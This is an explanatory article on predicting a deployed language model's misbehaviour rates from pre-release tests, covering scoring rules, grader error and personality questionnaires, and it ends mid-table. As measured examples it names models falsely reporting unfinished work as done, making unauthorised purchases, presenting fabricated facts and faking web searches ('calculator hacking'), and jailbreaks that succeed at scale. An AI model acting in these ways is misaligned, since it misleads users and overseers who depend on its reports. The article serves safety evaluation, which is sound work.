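# Predicting how a deployed AI model will behave from tests made before its release

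## What is being predicted, and from what?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. Before releasing a new model, a developer tests, for example, how often it helps with requests it should refuse and how often it reports work as finished when it has not done the work. The developer then decides whether to release the model. If it is released, people start using it for things the testers never tried. Alan Chan pointed out in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024) that responsible release decisions depend on predicting how a model will behave in real use, and that it is often unclear how much the tests reveal about this.

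An upstream measure is anything the developer measures before release, such as a test score or a rate of misbehaviour in a simulation. Downstream behaviour is what the model does in the situations the prediction is about, usually real use. The problem is to predict downstream behaviour from upstream measures.

### Why behaviour comes as a rate

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A 300-word response takes several hundred such draws, and an early one can change everything after it. Suppose a model did not test some code it wrote, and a user asks whether it did. If the reply starts with "Yes" two times in a hundred and with "No" the rest of the time, about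 two in a hundred users who ask will get a false report, even though the model and the question are the same each time.

Many recent models also write out a long chain of thought before they answer, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model at release.) The answer the user sees then also depends on every random draw in the reasoning.

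A prompt has a distribution of responses, and therefore a probability of producing any given behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the prompt's elicitation probability. One can estimate it by sampling many responses to the same prompt and counting how many show the behaviour. They found that many prompts have an elicitation probability below 1% but above zero, including some jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's refusals) that seem not to work because the model refuses nearly every time.

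The rate of a behaviour in use is the average of these probabilities over everything users send:

$$r = \sum_x D(x)\,p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the elicitation probability of prompt $x$, and $D(x)$ is the share of use that consists of $x$. An error in either factor can make a forecast of $r$ wrong. Testers may use a different mix of prompts from the one users send, which is called distribution shift, or the model may respond differently to the same prompt under test conditions.

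Production traffic is the conversations and tasks that users send to a released model. Nobody can read all of it, so a grader, usually another model but sometimes a person, marks whether a response shows a given behaviour. The realised rate is how often a fixed grader finds that behaviour in production traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured realised rates at OpenAI for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, using GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. In traffic from a later model, GPT-5.4, the grader found disallowed harassment content in 63.4 of every 100,000 responses and disallowed self-harm content in 3.7.

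Those figures cover only part of what people do with OpenAI's models. The team left out company accounts, the coding product Codex, access through other developers' software, and every conversation with a file attached. The figures also depend on the grader. If it misses half the cases both before and after release, the forecast will look just as accurate, but both numbers will be half what they should be.

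### The behavioural profile

A behavioural profile is a set of pre-release measurements of how a model tends to behave, used to predict its later behaviour. The closest thing to this that developers publish is the system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long.

Much of a system card consists of benchmark scores, which are results on fixed sets of tasks. Chan distinguishes tests of capabilities, such as whether the model can give useful instructions for building a weapon, from tests of tendencies, such as whether it favours one sex when it rates job applications. Most benchmarks test capabilities, so they are only indirect evidence of how a model will behave.

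Rates of misbehaviour on chosen prompts are more direct. OpenAI collects difficult conversations from production traffic, especially ones that its existing models did not yet handle well, and reports how often a new model responds safely to them. Researchers also use questionnaires. They give a model personality and value questions that psychologists wrote for people, or ask it about itself, and score the answers. Anthropic, for instance, interviews its models about their circumstances and records how positively the models rate those circumstances.

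In a simulated audit, one model writes the user's messages and makes up the results of any tool calls, the model under test responds, and another model scores what happened. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of how Anthropic does this, describes 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenario descriptions and scored on roughly 30 aspects of behaviour. The last source of evidence is replayed conversations, in which the developer takes real conversations with an older model, removes the old response and has the model it is considering releasing write a new one. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its own employees' coding tasks this way before it released GPT-6 Astra.

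A very small profile might look like this. The models and numbers are invented. Model B is the candidate, and it would replace model A.

| Behaviour and test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a disallowed answer (1,000 difficult prompts about self-harm) | 6% | 4% |
| Reports a coding task as finished when it is not (500 tasks) | 9% | 12% |
| Buys something without the user's approval (2,000 simulated office sessions) | 1.5% | 1.5% |

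### What one might want to predict

Someone deciding whether to release model B could put quite different questions to this table:

- In what share of all real conversations will B give a disallowed answer about self-harm?
- Will false reports of finished work become more common when B replaces A?
- Which is worse, A or B, and in which situations is B at its worst?
- What will B do with one particular prompt, say the one a journalist is about to send?
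- Will B ever, even once, cause some severe harm?

Being right about one of these is no guarantee of being right about the others.

The share of all conversations is the hardest to read off a table like this, because the testers chose the prompts for their difficulty. Williams and colleagues list an unsafe rate of 15.9% for GPT-5.1 on OpenAI's difficult prompts about hate, but the rate in production traffic was 38 in 100,000, about 400 times lower. When GPT-5.2 replaced it, the test rate fell to 2.1% and the production rate to 17.8 in 100,000. The test correctly indicated the direction of the change, but the 15.9% was never meant as an estimate of what users would see, and could not have served as one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) separates two purposes of pre-release testing, which are to stress the model in situations that will hardly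 ever come up and to find out which kinds of misbehaviour to expect and how often. Difficult prompts suit the first purpose, but their difficulty makes them a poor sample of ordinary use.

A forecast can also be close to the actual rate but wrong about whether the rate will rise or fall. Williams and colleagues replayed conversations to estimate that GPT-5.4 would produce disallowed sexual content in 92.1 of every 100,000 responses. The rate in production was 110.2, so the estimate was off by a factor of 1.2. But the same method had given 100.3 for GPT-5.2, so it predicted a fall, while the production rate rose from 88.7 to 110.2. For extremist content, the method got the direction right but underestimated the size of the change. It predicted a rise from 0.7 to 1.3 per 100,000 responses between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and the production rate rose about eighteenfold.

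Predicting how versions of a model will rank is easier than predicting how well each will perform, at least when the differences are large. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compared four versions of a customer-service agent on simulated conversations and in production. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but reversed the order of the middle two. The worst version scored 0.556 in simulation and 0.437 in production, so the simulation would have helped a company avoid that version but not predict accurately how well it would perform.

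Predicting the response to a particular prompt requires more than an average rate, which hides how the risk is spread across prompts. A behaviour with a rate of one in a thousand may have a 0.1% chance of occurring on every prompt, or it may always occur on one prompt in a thousand and never on the rest. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second, anyone who finds the bad prompt can reliably reproduce the behaviour and pass the prompt on.

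All five questions apply only to behaviours that someone has already thought of. The table has no row for a kind of misbehaviour that first appears in the new model, so Williams and colleagues check separately whether their list of behaviours missed anything important.

### The model and the system around it

People use a deployed model as part of a system that also includes a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's first message), tools such as web search or email, and filters that block some requests or responses. Many tests measure the model alone. OpenAI, for example, runs its difficult prompts without the surrounding safeguards to check that the model's underlying behaviour is good enough by itself. This check is sensible, but it does not measure how the whole system behaves.

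The difference can be large. OpenAI tested several models on office tasks where things could go wrong, such as unauthorised purchases or data disclosures. It ran the tests with and without the product's default confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user.

| Share of tasks with a misaligned outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
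| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Adding the policy, a page of instructions, cut Sol's rate by more than half but barely changed Astra's, so Sol's rate went from more than five times Astra's to less than three times. Luna and Sol also swapped ranks, though the gap between them is small enough that this may be chance.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the numbers set during training that define a model) but different safeguards. Fable is for general use and blocks some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted organisations and is more permissive. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors. One model therefore has at least two sets of behaviour after release, so the Anthropic card has to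 state in each section which configuration the testers used.

Sometimes a developer fixes a problem by changing the system around the model rather than the model itself. In tests of the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic found that responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm had got worse in some respects. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat site. Other companies that build products on the same model write their own system prompts, so their users do not automatically get the fix.

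The system also changes after release. Developers update system prompts while a model is in use, and users change what they ask for. In the OpenAI data, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more over the weeks of a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. A forecast therefore needs to specify the period it covers. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues chose this period in advance: 7 to 21 days after release.

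### The gap in scale

The question about a single severe failure depends on numbers in a way the others do not. Jones and colleagues put the usual size of a test set at hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions of queries a day. If each query has a probability $p$ of causing the failure, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ queries is

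$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Suppose the probability $p$ of a failure on any one query is one in a million. A test of 5,000 prompts then has about a 0.5% chance of showing the failure even once, but a billion queries after release will produce about a thousand failures.

The calculation would give the same result even if the 5,000 prompts were a perfect random sample of what users send. Attackers make the problem worse because they keep trying. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak that fails in thousands of attempts during testing but works after a million in real use.

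## How is a prediction of model behaviour scored?

A developer can check a forecast only after release, by running the same grader on production traffic and comparing the resulting rate with the forecast. A forecast can do well on one score and badly on another. For example, OpenAI's forecast for sexual content in GPT-5.4 was close to the realised rate but wrong about the direction of the change.

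Below, $p$ is the predicted rate of a behaviour and $q$ is its actual rate. When there are several behaviours, $C$ is their number, and $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the predicted and actual rates of behaviour $i$.

### Direction and distance

Directional accuracy is the share of behaviours for which the predicted change has the same sign as the actual one:

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\mathbf{1}\left[\operatorname{sign}(\Delta p_i)=\operatorname{sign}(\Delta q_i)\right]$$

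Here $\Delta p_i$ is the predicted change from the previous model, $\Delta q_i$ is the actual change, and the bracket counts as 1 when the signs match and 0 when they don't. The score suits the simplest question before a release, whether a problem will get worse. A method whose predictions are always too low by the same factor can still score well.

The score depends on the baseline used to calculate the predicted change. Williams and colleagues compare the new model's simulated rate with the old model's simulated rate. For sexual content, this gave an incorrect forecast of a fall. Comparing the new model's simulated rate (92.1 per 100,000) with the old model's production rate (88.7) would have given a correct forecast of a rise.

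The size of a change does not affect the score. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of disallowed self-harm content in production barely changed, falling from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000, but the simulation had predicted a slight rise, so its prediction counted as wrong. Williams and colleagues therefore also give the score for only those behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This excludes most of the cases where predicting the direction is largely a matter of chance, but nobody knows before release which behaviours will change that much.

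The baseline to beat can be higher than 50%. Of the 13 changes of that size in disallowed content, 8 were rises, so always predicting a rise would have been right 8 times. Predictions based on OpenAI's difficult test prompts were right 7 times. Three of their six errors were ties, which count as misses. The ties occurred because no model gave an unsafe answer to any of the prompts about extremism.

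Multiplicative error measures distance instead:

$$\max\left(\frac{p}{q},\frac{q}{p}\right)$$

The score is the larger of the forecast and realised rates divided by the smaller, so it is 1 for an exact forecast and 2 for a forecast that is half or double the realised rate. It is a ratio because rates of misbehaviour differ so much. In GPT-5.4's traffic they ranged from about 2 to about 320 per 100,000, so an error of 5 per 100,000 is trivial for the most common behaviour but more than double the rate of the rarest.

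A percentage error would also adjust for scale, but it penalises overestimates more than underestimates. Morley, Brito and Welling (2018), in *Measures of Model Performance Based On the Log Accuracy Ratio*, give the example of predicting 1,000 when the outcome is 500, an error of 100%, and predicting 500 when the outcome is 1,000, an error of only 50%. An underestimate can never be wrong by more than 100%, so a forecaster who fears a poor score does best to guess low, which is a bad incentive for a safety forecast. Morley and colleagues, who work on space weather, recommend starting from $\log(p/q)$, which has the same size for an overestimate and an underestimate by the same factor. Multiplicative error is that size converted back to a ratio.

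A ratio is unstable when there are few cases. GPT-5.4's rate for self-harm content, 3.7 per 100,000, comes from about 26 responses in a sample of 700,000. Chance alone can move a count that small by about 20% either way, so even a prediction equal to the true rate would often appear to be off by a factor of 1.2.

For rates of similar size, the plain difference works well. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared ways of predicting how often 12 models would, for example, abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. Along with correlations they report the mean absolute error and the signed bias:

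$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}|p_i-q_i|\qquad\qquad \text{bias}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}(p_i-q_i)$$

The bias is negative when a method understates rates on average. A poor method can have a bias near zero, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test questions and asked them about either themselves or AI agents in general. The two approaches had almost the same mean absolute error, 0.23 and 0.24, but their biases were −0.09 and −0.02.

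When calculated on production rates, the mean absolute error mostly reflects the errors on the few most common behaviours. In OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.4, one behaviour out of twenty accounts for about 41% of the total absolute error. OpenAI calls this behaviour "fabricated facts", where the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates that it isn't.

### Correlation

The Pearson correlation between predicted and realised rates is

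$$\frac{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)(q_i-\bar q)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (q_i-\bar q)^2}}$$

where $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ are the averages. It is 1 if the realised rates rise in a straight line with the predicted ones, about 0 if the two are unrelated, and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises. The items can be different behaviours, or, as in Blandfort and Pawar's study, different situations in which the same behaviour might occur. In that form it suits the question of where a model is at its worst.

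Correlation does not measure whether predicted rates are too high or too low overall, so a forecast of exactly ten times the actual rate for every item gets a perfect correlation. If the forecast is the same for every item, the correlation is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Blandfort and Pawar score such a forecast as 0.

Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation calculated on ranks instead of rates, so it depends only on the order of the rates, and one extreme value has less influence. In Blandfort and Pawar's data, switching from Pearson to Spearman changed no method's average correlation by more than 0.05.

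When rates span two orders of magnitude, researchers usually correlate their logarithms, so that two or three common behaviours do not decide the result. A high correlation is then easy to get, because some behaviours are common in every model and others are rare in every model. Across the 20 behaviours in the rates that Williams and colleagues publish for GPT-5.4, the log-scale correlation between simulated and realised rates is about 0.88. Using the previous model's rates as the forecast (the previous-rate baseline) gives about 0.87, even though this baseline assumes that nothing will change and so has no skill at predicting change.

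A harder test is to correlate the predicted change in each behaviour with the actual change, measuring both from the previous model's production rate. On the same data, again using logarithms, the simulation's correlation is only about 0.4. Excluding one behaviour that the simulation badly underestimated would raise it to about 0.7, so this correlation is fragile too.

Weather forecasters know that pooling forecasts from places with different climates can make the forecasts look more skilful than they are. *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) describes an imaginary planet with two small islands, one warmer than the other, where the best anyone can do is draw a temperature at random from the island's usual range. If the forecasts from both islands are pooled, standard scores credit them with skill merely because they are higher for the warmer island. This apparent skill grows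 as the difference between the two climates grows. The paper recommends scoring each place separately against its own usual weather. For model behaviour, this means comparing each forecast with that behaviour's own past rate.

### Predictions about single responses

A forecaster might also predict what a model will do with one particular prompt. The forecast is then a probability $p$ that the response will show the behaviour, and the outcome $y$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average over many responses of

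$$(p-y)^2$$

and lower is better. Glenn Brier proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, tell it, Brier wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. Statisticians now call such a score proper: forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If no other report does equally well, the score is strictly proper.

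Some natural-looking scores fail this test. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting practice, mentions the linear score, which gives the forecaster the probability they assigned to what happened. If you believe that a failure has a 70% chance, reporting 70% gives you an expected score of $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.58$. Reporting 100% gives you 0.7, so exaggerating raises your expected score. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that the zero–one loss, which counts only whether the forecast was on the correct side of 50%, is proper but not strictly proper. Forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score. Directional accuracy has much the same defect.

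The Brier score is strictly proper. If the true probability is $\theta$, its expected value is

$$\theta(1-\theta)+(p-\theta)^2$$

and only $p=\theta$ makes the second term vanish. For rare events, though, this formula has an awkward consequence, which Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, point out. A forecast of zero adds $\theta^2$ to the expected score, and any forecast above $2\theta$ adds more than that. So if a behaviour occurs in 3 of every 100,000 responses, a forecast that it will never happen gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 7 in 100,000. Few people responsible for a release would agree with that ranking.

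AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the forecast separates responses that show the behaviour (bad responses) from those that don't (good responses). For a given threshold, one flags every response with a predicted probability above it. The hit rate is the share of bad responses flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share of good responses flagged. Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold gives a curve, and AUROC is the area under it. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad response had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

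Halving every predicted probability leaves AUROC unchanged, so AUROC cannot show whether a predicted rate is right. It can also be high when the forecast is of little practical use. For example, if a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 responses, a million responses will contain about 100 bad ones. A forecaster that, at some threshold, catches 90% of bad responses with a false alarm rate of 1% will flag about 90 of them, along with about 10,000 good ones, so more than 99% of its flags will be false alarms.

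AUROC does not measure calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the behaviour occurs in 2% of the responses to which they gave a probability of 2%, in 10% of those to which they gave 10%, and so on. Anyone who knows the average rate can be perfectly calibrated by assigning it to every response, but their AUROC will be 0.5. A useful forecast of single responses must therefore be calibrated and also give clearly different probabilities to different prompts. Williams and colleagues use the word more loosely, with "rate calibration" meaning how close the predicted overall rates were to the actual ones.

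### The likelihood of the observed counts

For overall rates, the data are counts. A sample of $N$ production responses contains $K$ that the grader marks as showing the behaviour. If the true rate were $p$ and the responses were independent, the probability of getting exactly $K$ would be $\binom{N}{K}p^K(1-p)^{N-K}$. Taking the logarithm, changing the sign and dropping the part that does not depend on $p$ gives the binomial negative log-likelihood, or NLL:

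$$\text{NLL}(p)=-\left(K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)\right)$$

This score is high when the forecast gave the observed count a low probability. Williams and colleagues divided it by $N$ and averaged it across behaviours for their preregistered formal comparisons. They use multiplicative error for most of their descriptions because it is closer to what they care about, but they consider it poorly suited to statistical tests.

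NLL is strictly proper. If the true rate is $\theta$, then $K$ is on average $N\theta$, and the expected NLL per response is

$$-\theta\log p-(1-\theta)\log(1-p)$$

Its slope with respect to $p$ is

$$-\frac{\theta}{p}+\frac{1-\theta}{1-p}=\frac{p-\theta}{p(1-p)}$$

The slope is negative when $p$ is below $\theta$ and positive when $p$ is above it, so the expected NLL is lowest only when the forecast $p$ equals the true rate $\theta$.

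Zero counts need care. Suppose a developer simulates 200,000 responses, finds no case of a behaviour, and predicts a rate of exactly zero. If production traffic then contains a single case, $\log p$ is minus infinity and the NLL is infinite. No amount of accuracy on other behaviours could make up for that. Multiplicative error breaks down in the same way, because it divides by zero. The remedy that Williams and colleagues use is Jeffreys smoothing, which replaces $K/N$ by

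$$\frac{K+\tfrac12}{N+1}$$

This amounts to adding half a case and half a non-case to the sample. In Bayesian terms, the result is the expected rate after seeing the data, given a particular prior that favours rates near 0 or 1.

With 200,000 responses and no cases, the smoothed rate is 0.25 per 100,000, which is a reasonable guess. With only 2,000 responses and no cases, it is 25 per 100,000, which is higher than the realised rate of half the behaviours OpenAI tracked in GPT-5.4. This estimate comes almost entirely from the half-case added to keep the arithmetic finite, so it isn't evidence of how often a rare behaviour occurs.

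Multiplicative error is not a proper score. If a behaviour is so rare that most production samples contain no cases, the forecast with the lowest average error is close to whatever number the analyst substitutes for zero, even when the true rate is lower.

### Two errors compared

Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better, even with unlimited data. For example, one behaviour might occur in 3 of every 100,000 responses and another in 268. One forecaster predicts the more common behaviour's rate exactly but underestimates the rarer one's by a factor of 21. Another predicts the rarer behaviour's rate exactly but underestimates the more common one's by a factor of 1.5.

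The amount by which the expected NLL per response exceeds its minimum is

$$\theta\log\frac{\theta}{p}+(1-\theta)\log\frac{1-\theta}{1-p}$$

For small rates and an underestimate by a factor of $k$, so that $p=\theta/k$, this is very nearly

$$\theta\left(\log k-1+\frac1k\right)$$

With natural logarithms, the rare behaviour costs $3\times(3.04-1+0.05)\approx6.3$ per 100,000 responses, and the common one costs $268\times(0.405-1+0.667)\approx19.3$.

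| | Rare behaviour | Common behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| True rate per 100,000 | 3 | 268 |
| Predicted rate per 100,000 | 0.14 | 179 |
| Multiplicative error | 21 | 1.5 |
| Absolute error per 100,000 | 2.9 | 89 |
| Extra NLL per 100,000 responses | 6.3 | 19.3 |
| Extra Brier score per 100,000 responses | 0.00008 | 0.08 |

The 21-fold miss is far worse than the 1.5-fold miss by multiplicative error, but its penalty is about a third as large under NLL and about a thousandth as large under the Brier score.

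Because of the $\theta$ at the front of the formula, an error by a given factor raises NLL in proportion to how common the behaviour is, so an average of NLL across behaviours mostly reflects accuracy on the common ones. In OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.4, the simulation underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, by a factor of 21. It underestimated fabricated facts by a factor of only 2.5, but that error raised the average NLL more. The simulation's average NLL was slightly worse than that of the previous-rate baseline, but it would have been better than the baseline's if fabricated facts had been excluded.

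There are good reasons to give common behaviours more weight. More people encounter them, and a large sample gives much firmer evidence that a forecast was wrong, whereas a few extra cases of a rare behaviour may be luck. But a developer who wants early warning of new problems should worry more about the 21-fold error, which is visible only when each behaviour is examined separately.

NLL also penalises overestimates more than underestimates by the same factor. The penalty for overestimating by a factor of $k$ is about $\theta(k-1-\log k)$. For the rare behaviour and a factor of 21, that is 51 per 100,000 responses, eight times the penalty for the underestimate. Someone who thinks missing a problem is more dangerous than raising a false alarm would want underestimates to be penalised more.

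None of these scores accounts for severity. The table would be the same if the rare behaviour were giving usable instructions for a weapon and the common one were a harmless exaggeration. One could weight each behaviour's score by how much harm the behaviour does, but someone would have to choose the weights. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, a guide from an Australian centre for weather research, similarly distinguishes a forecast's quality from its value. If a weather model correctly predicts scattered thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong spots, most scores will be poor, although the forecast may have been good enough to justify a public warning. A developer could also find a forecast useful if it got every rate wrong by a factor of three but identified the one behaviour that needed fixing.

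### What does a score have to beat?

A multiplicative error of 1.5 is impressive if rates usually change tenfold between models, and poor if they usually change by a tenth. Forecasters therefore compare a score with that of a simple reference forecast, and call the improvement skill. Hamill and Juras give the standard form for the Brier score:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{score of the forecast}}{\text{score of the reference}}$$

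It is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one no better than the reference, and negative for one that is worse.

The natural comparison for a prediction about a new release is the previous-rate baseline, which assumes that nothing has changed since the last release. It is hard to beat because it is measured on real users of the real product, often over hundreds of thousands of responses, and its only error is to miss what changed. Forecasts of no change do well elsewhere too. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) had language models predict how AI training runs would continue. When forecasting one run at a time, no forecaster did better across the different sources of data than repeating the last value. On flat stretches, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly predicted a gain of more than 1% in 81% of its answers, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 85%.

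The baseline has a drawback for release decisions because it uses no information about the candidate model. It would give the same forecast for a much safer model as for a much more dangerous one. A method that has the same average score but predicts most of the large changes may be well worth using.

Williams and colleagues also test whether a difference from the baseline could be due to luck. They take the difference in NLL for each behaviour, flip the signs in every possible combination, and count how often the average is at least as favourable to their method as the actual average. With 20 behaviours there are about a million combinations. If many of them give such a result, the data do not show that either method is better. Because the test uses the average difference, a few common behaviours can also dominate its result.

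If the question is whether a method knows anything about one particular model, the reference should be other models. Many models find the same situations difficult, so a forecast can correlate well with a model's behaviour without containing anything specific to that model. Blandfort and Pawar average the measured rates of the other models in their study and use that as a forecast. It did better than any of their methods that asked the model itself. They also estimate how much there is to know about a model beyond this average:

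$$1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the other models' average and the model's measured rates, and $c$ is the highest correlation any prediction could reach. The result was about 0.04 for models' accuracy on exam questions in different subjects. Nearly all the measurable variation was common to the models, so a test of self-knowledge on that data could hardly have succeeded.

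Measured rates contain sampling noise, so even a forecaster who knew every true rate would not match them exactly. The highest reachable correlation, called the noise ceiling, is therefore below 1. Suppose a behaviour's true rate averages 20% and varies across situations with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 20 questions per situation, sampling noise has a standard deviation of about 9 points, and the true rates would correlate with the measured ones at only about 0.49. With 200 questions per situation, the correlation would be about 0.87. A forecast with a correlation of 0.4 reaches about 80% of the ceiling in the small test and less than half of it in the large one.

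Nobody knows the true rates, so Blandfort and Pawar estimate the ceiling with a parametric bootstrap. They simulate two new datasets, treating each situation's measured rate as the true one and keeping its number of samples. They then correlate the two datasets across situations. The average correlation over 300 repetitions is the reliability of the data. The ceiling is the square root of the reliability, because both simulated datasets contain noise, whereas a perfect forecast would have none. They exclude any combination of model and test with a reliability below 0.5, which means a ceiling below about 0.71.

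Simulating from measured rates tends to overestimate the ceiling, because measured rates vary more than the true ones. In the example with 20 questions, the method would give a ceiling of about 0.76 instead of 0.49. An estimate is still much better than none, because without one a low correlation could mean either that the forecast was bad or that there was nothing to predict.

### When forecast and outcome share a grader

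All of these scores take the realised rate as the truth, but it is only what the grader found. Two numbers describe a grader's mistakes. Sensitivity, $s$, is the share of real cases that it flags. Specificity, $t$, is the share of clean responses that it leaves unflagged. If the true rate is $\theta$, the rate it reports is on average

$$\theta s+(1-\theta)(1-t)$$

as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) sets out. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the reported rate is therefore too high when the behaviour is rare and too low when it is common. Most misbehaviour in production is very rare, so false alarms are the main worry.

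Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%, and the true rate of a behaviour is 10 per 100,000 in the simulation but 30 per 100,000 in production.

| Per 100,000 responses | Simulation | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 10 | 30 |
| Real cases flagged | 8 | 24 |
| Clean responses flagged by mistake | 100 | 100 |
| Rate the grader reports | 108 | 124 |

The forecast of 108 has a multiplicative error of only 1.15 against the outcome of 124 because both numbers include about a hundred false alarms. Without the false alarms, both numbers would be several times smaller and the outcome would be about three times the forecast. Collecting more responses would only make the agreement look more certain.

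If one knows the grader's error rates, one can solve the equation for the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+t-1}{s+t-1}$$

where $\hat p$ is the reported rate. Applied to the simulation in the table, it recovers the true 10 per 100,000. But it needs the specificity to extraordinary precision. If one believed the specificity was 99.89% instead of 99.9%, the corrected rate would be negative. Even if people checked 100,000 clean responses by hand, the estimated rate of false alarms would still have a standard error of about 10 per 100,000, as large as the rate one is trying to measure.

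For rare behaviours, it is more practical to have people read the flagged responses. The simulation has only 108 of these per 100,000, and removing those flagged by mistake would leave 8, close to the true number. However, the reviewers would not see the real cases that the grader missed, and the number of missed cases may change from one model to the next. For instance, OpenAI's grader finds fabricated facts by looking for a conflict between the answer and the model's written reasoning. If a new model wrote down less of its reasoning, the grader would find fewer cases both in the simulation and in production, and the forecast of an improvement would appear correct.

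## Do personality and value questionnaires predict what a model does?

A questionnaire is one of the easiest ways to build a behavioural profile of a model. It needs no simulated users, and it needs no grader because the model answers with a number.

### From answers to a profile

The best-known personality questionnaires measure the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (roughly, a tendency to worry and get upset). Each item is a short statement, such as "I worry about things", and the respondent rates how well it fits from 1 to 5. Some items are reverse-keyed. For example, agreeing with "I keep my cool" counts towards low neuroticism, so the scorer replaces an answer $x$ with $6-x$. A trait's score is the average over its items, and the five scores make up the profile.

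Value surveys work in much the same way. The Portrait Values Questionnaire, which *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) used on models, describes 40 fictional people. Respondents use a six-point scale to rate how much each person resembles them, and the ratings give scores for ten basic values, including power and benevolence.

Researchers give a model a questionnaire by putting an item and the scale into a prompt and telling the model to reply with a number. They usually start a new conversation for each item so that earlier answers cannot affect later ones. Answers vary between runs and with the prompt's format, so most studies repeat each item and average the results. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) asked every item 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three levels of randomness. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize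 LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) showed the scale once from high to low and once from low to high.

### Reliability and predictive validity

A measure is reliable if it gives the same answer again. One can repeat the whole questionnaire, or check whether items meant to measure the same trait agree with each other. The usual index of this agreement is Cronbach's alpha. For $k$ items with an average correlation of $\bar r$ between them,

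$$\alpha=\frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.61 give an alpha of 0.94, which psychologists would normally take as good evidence that the items measure one thing.

A questionnaire has predictive validity if its scores forecast behaviour. In people, Big Five scores predict outcomes such as divorce and success at work, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Your LLM, Your Style*. But reliability, meaning consistent answers, does not guarantee validity. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 300 personality statements to 56 models, and five of the models gave the same number every time, which is perfectly consistent but useless for prediction.

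The evidence on reliability is mixed. *ActTraitBench* (2026) cites earlier work in which flagship models often gave inconsistent results when they took the same test again. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found scores that correlated at 0.965 or more across runs, but it used fixed wording and averaged many runs. Research that Contreras reviews found that paraphrasing the prompt can give the same model nearly the opposite profile.

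Even a valid questionnaire score doesn't measure how often a model will behave in a particular way. An agreeableness score of 4.2 might help a developer rank models, but to forecast how often a model will flatter users, the developer would need behavioural data from other models to convert scores into rates.

### How a response bias becomes a personality

Meyer and colleagues argue that most of what looks like personality in these profiles is a tendency to answer high or low regardless of the item's content. Four imaginary respondents to the two neuroticism items above can illustrate this.

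| Respondent | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Score from first item only | Score from second item only | Score from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
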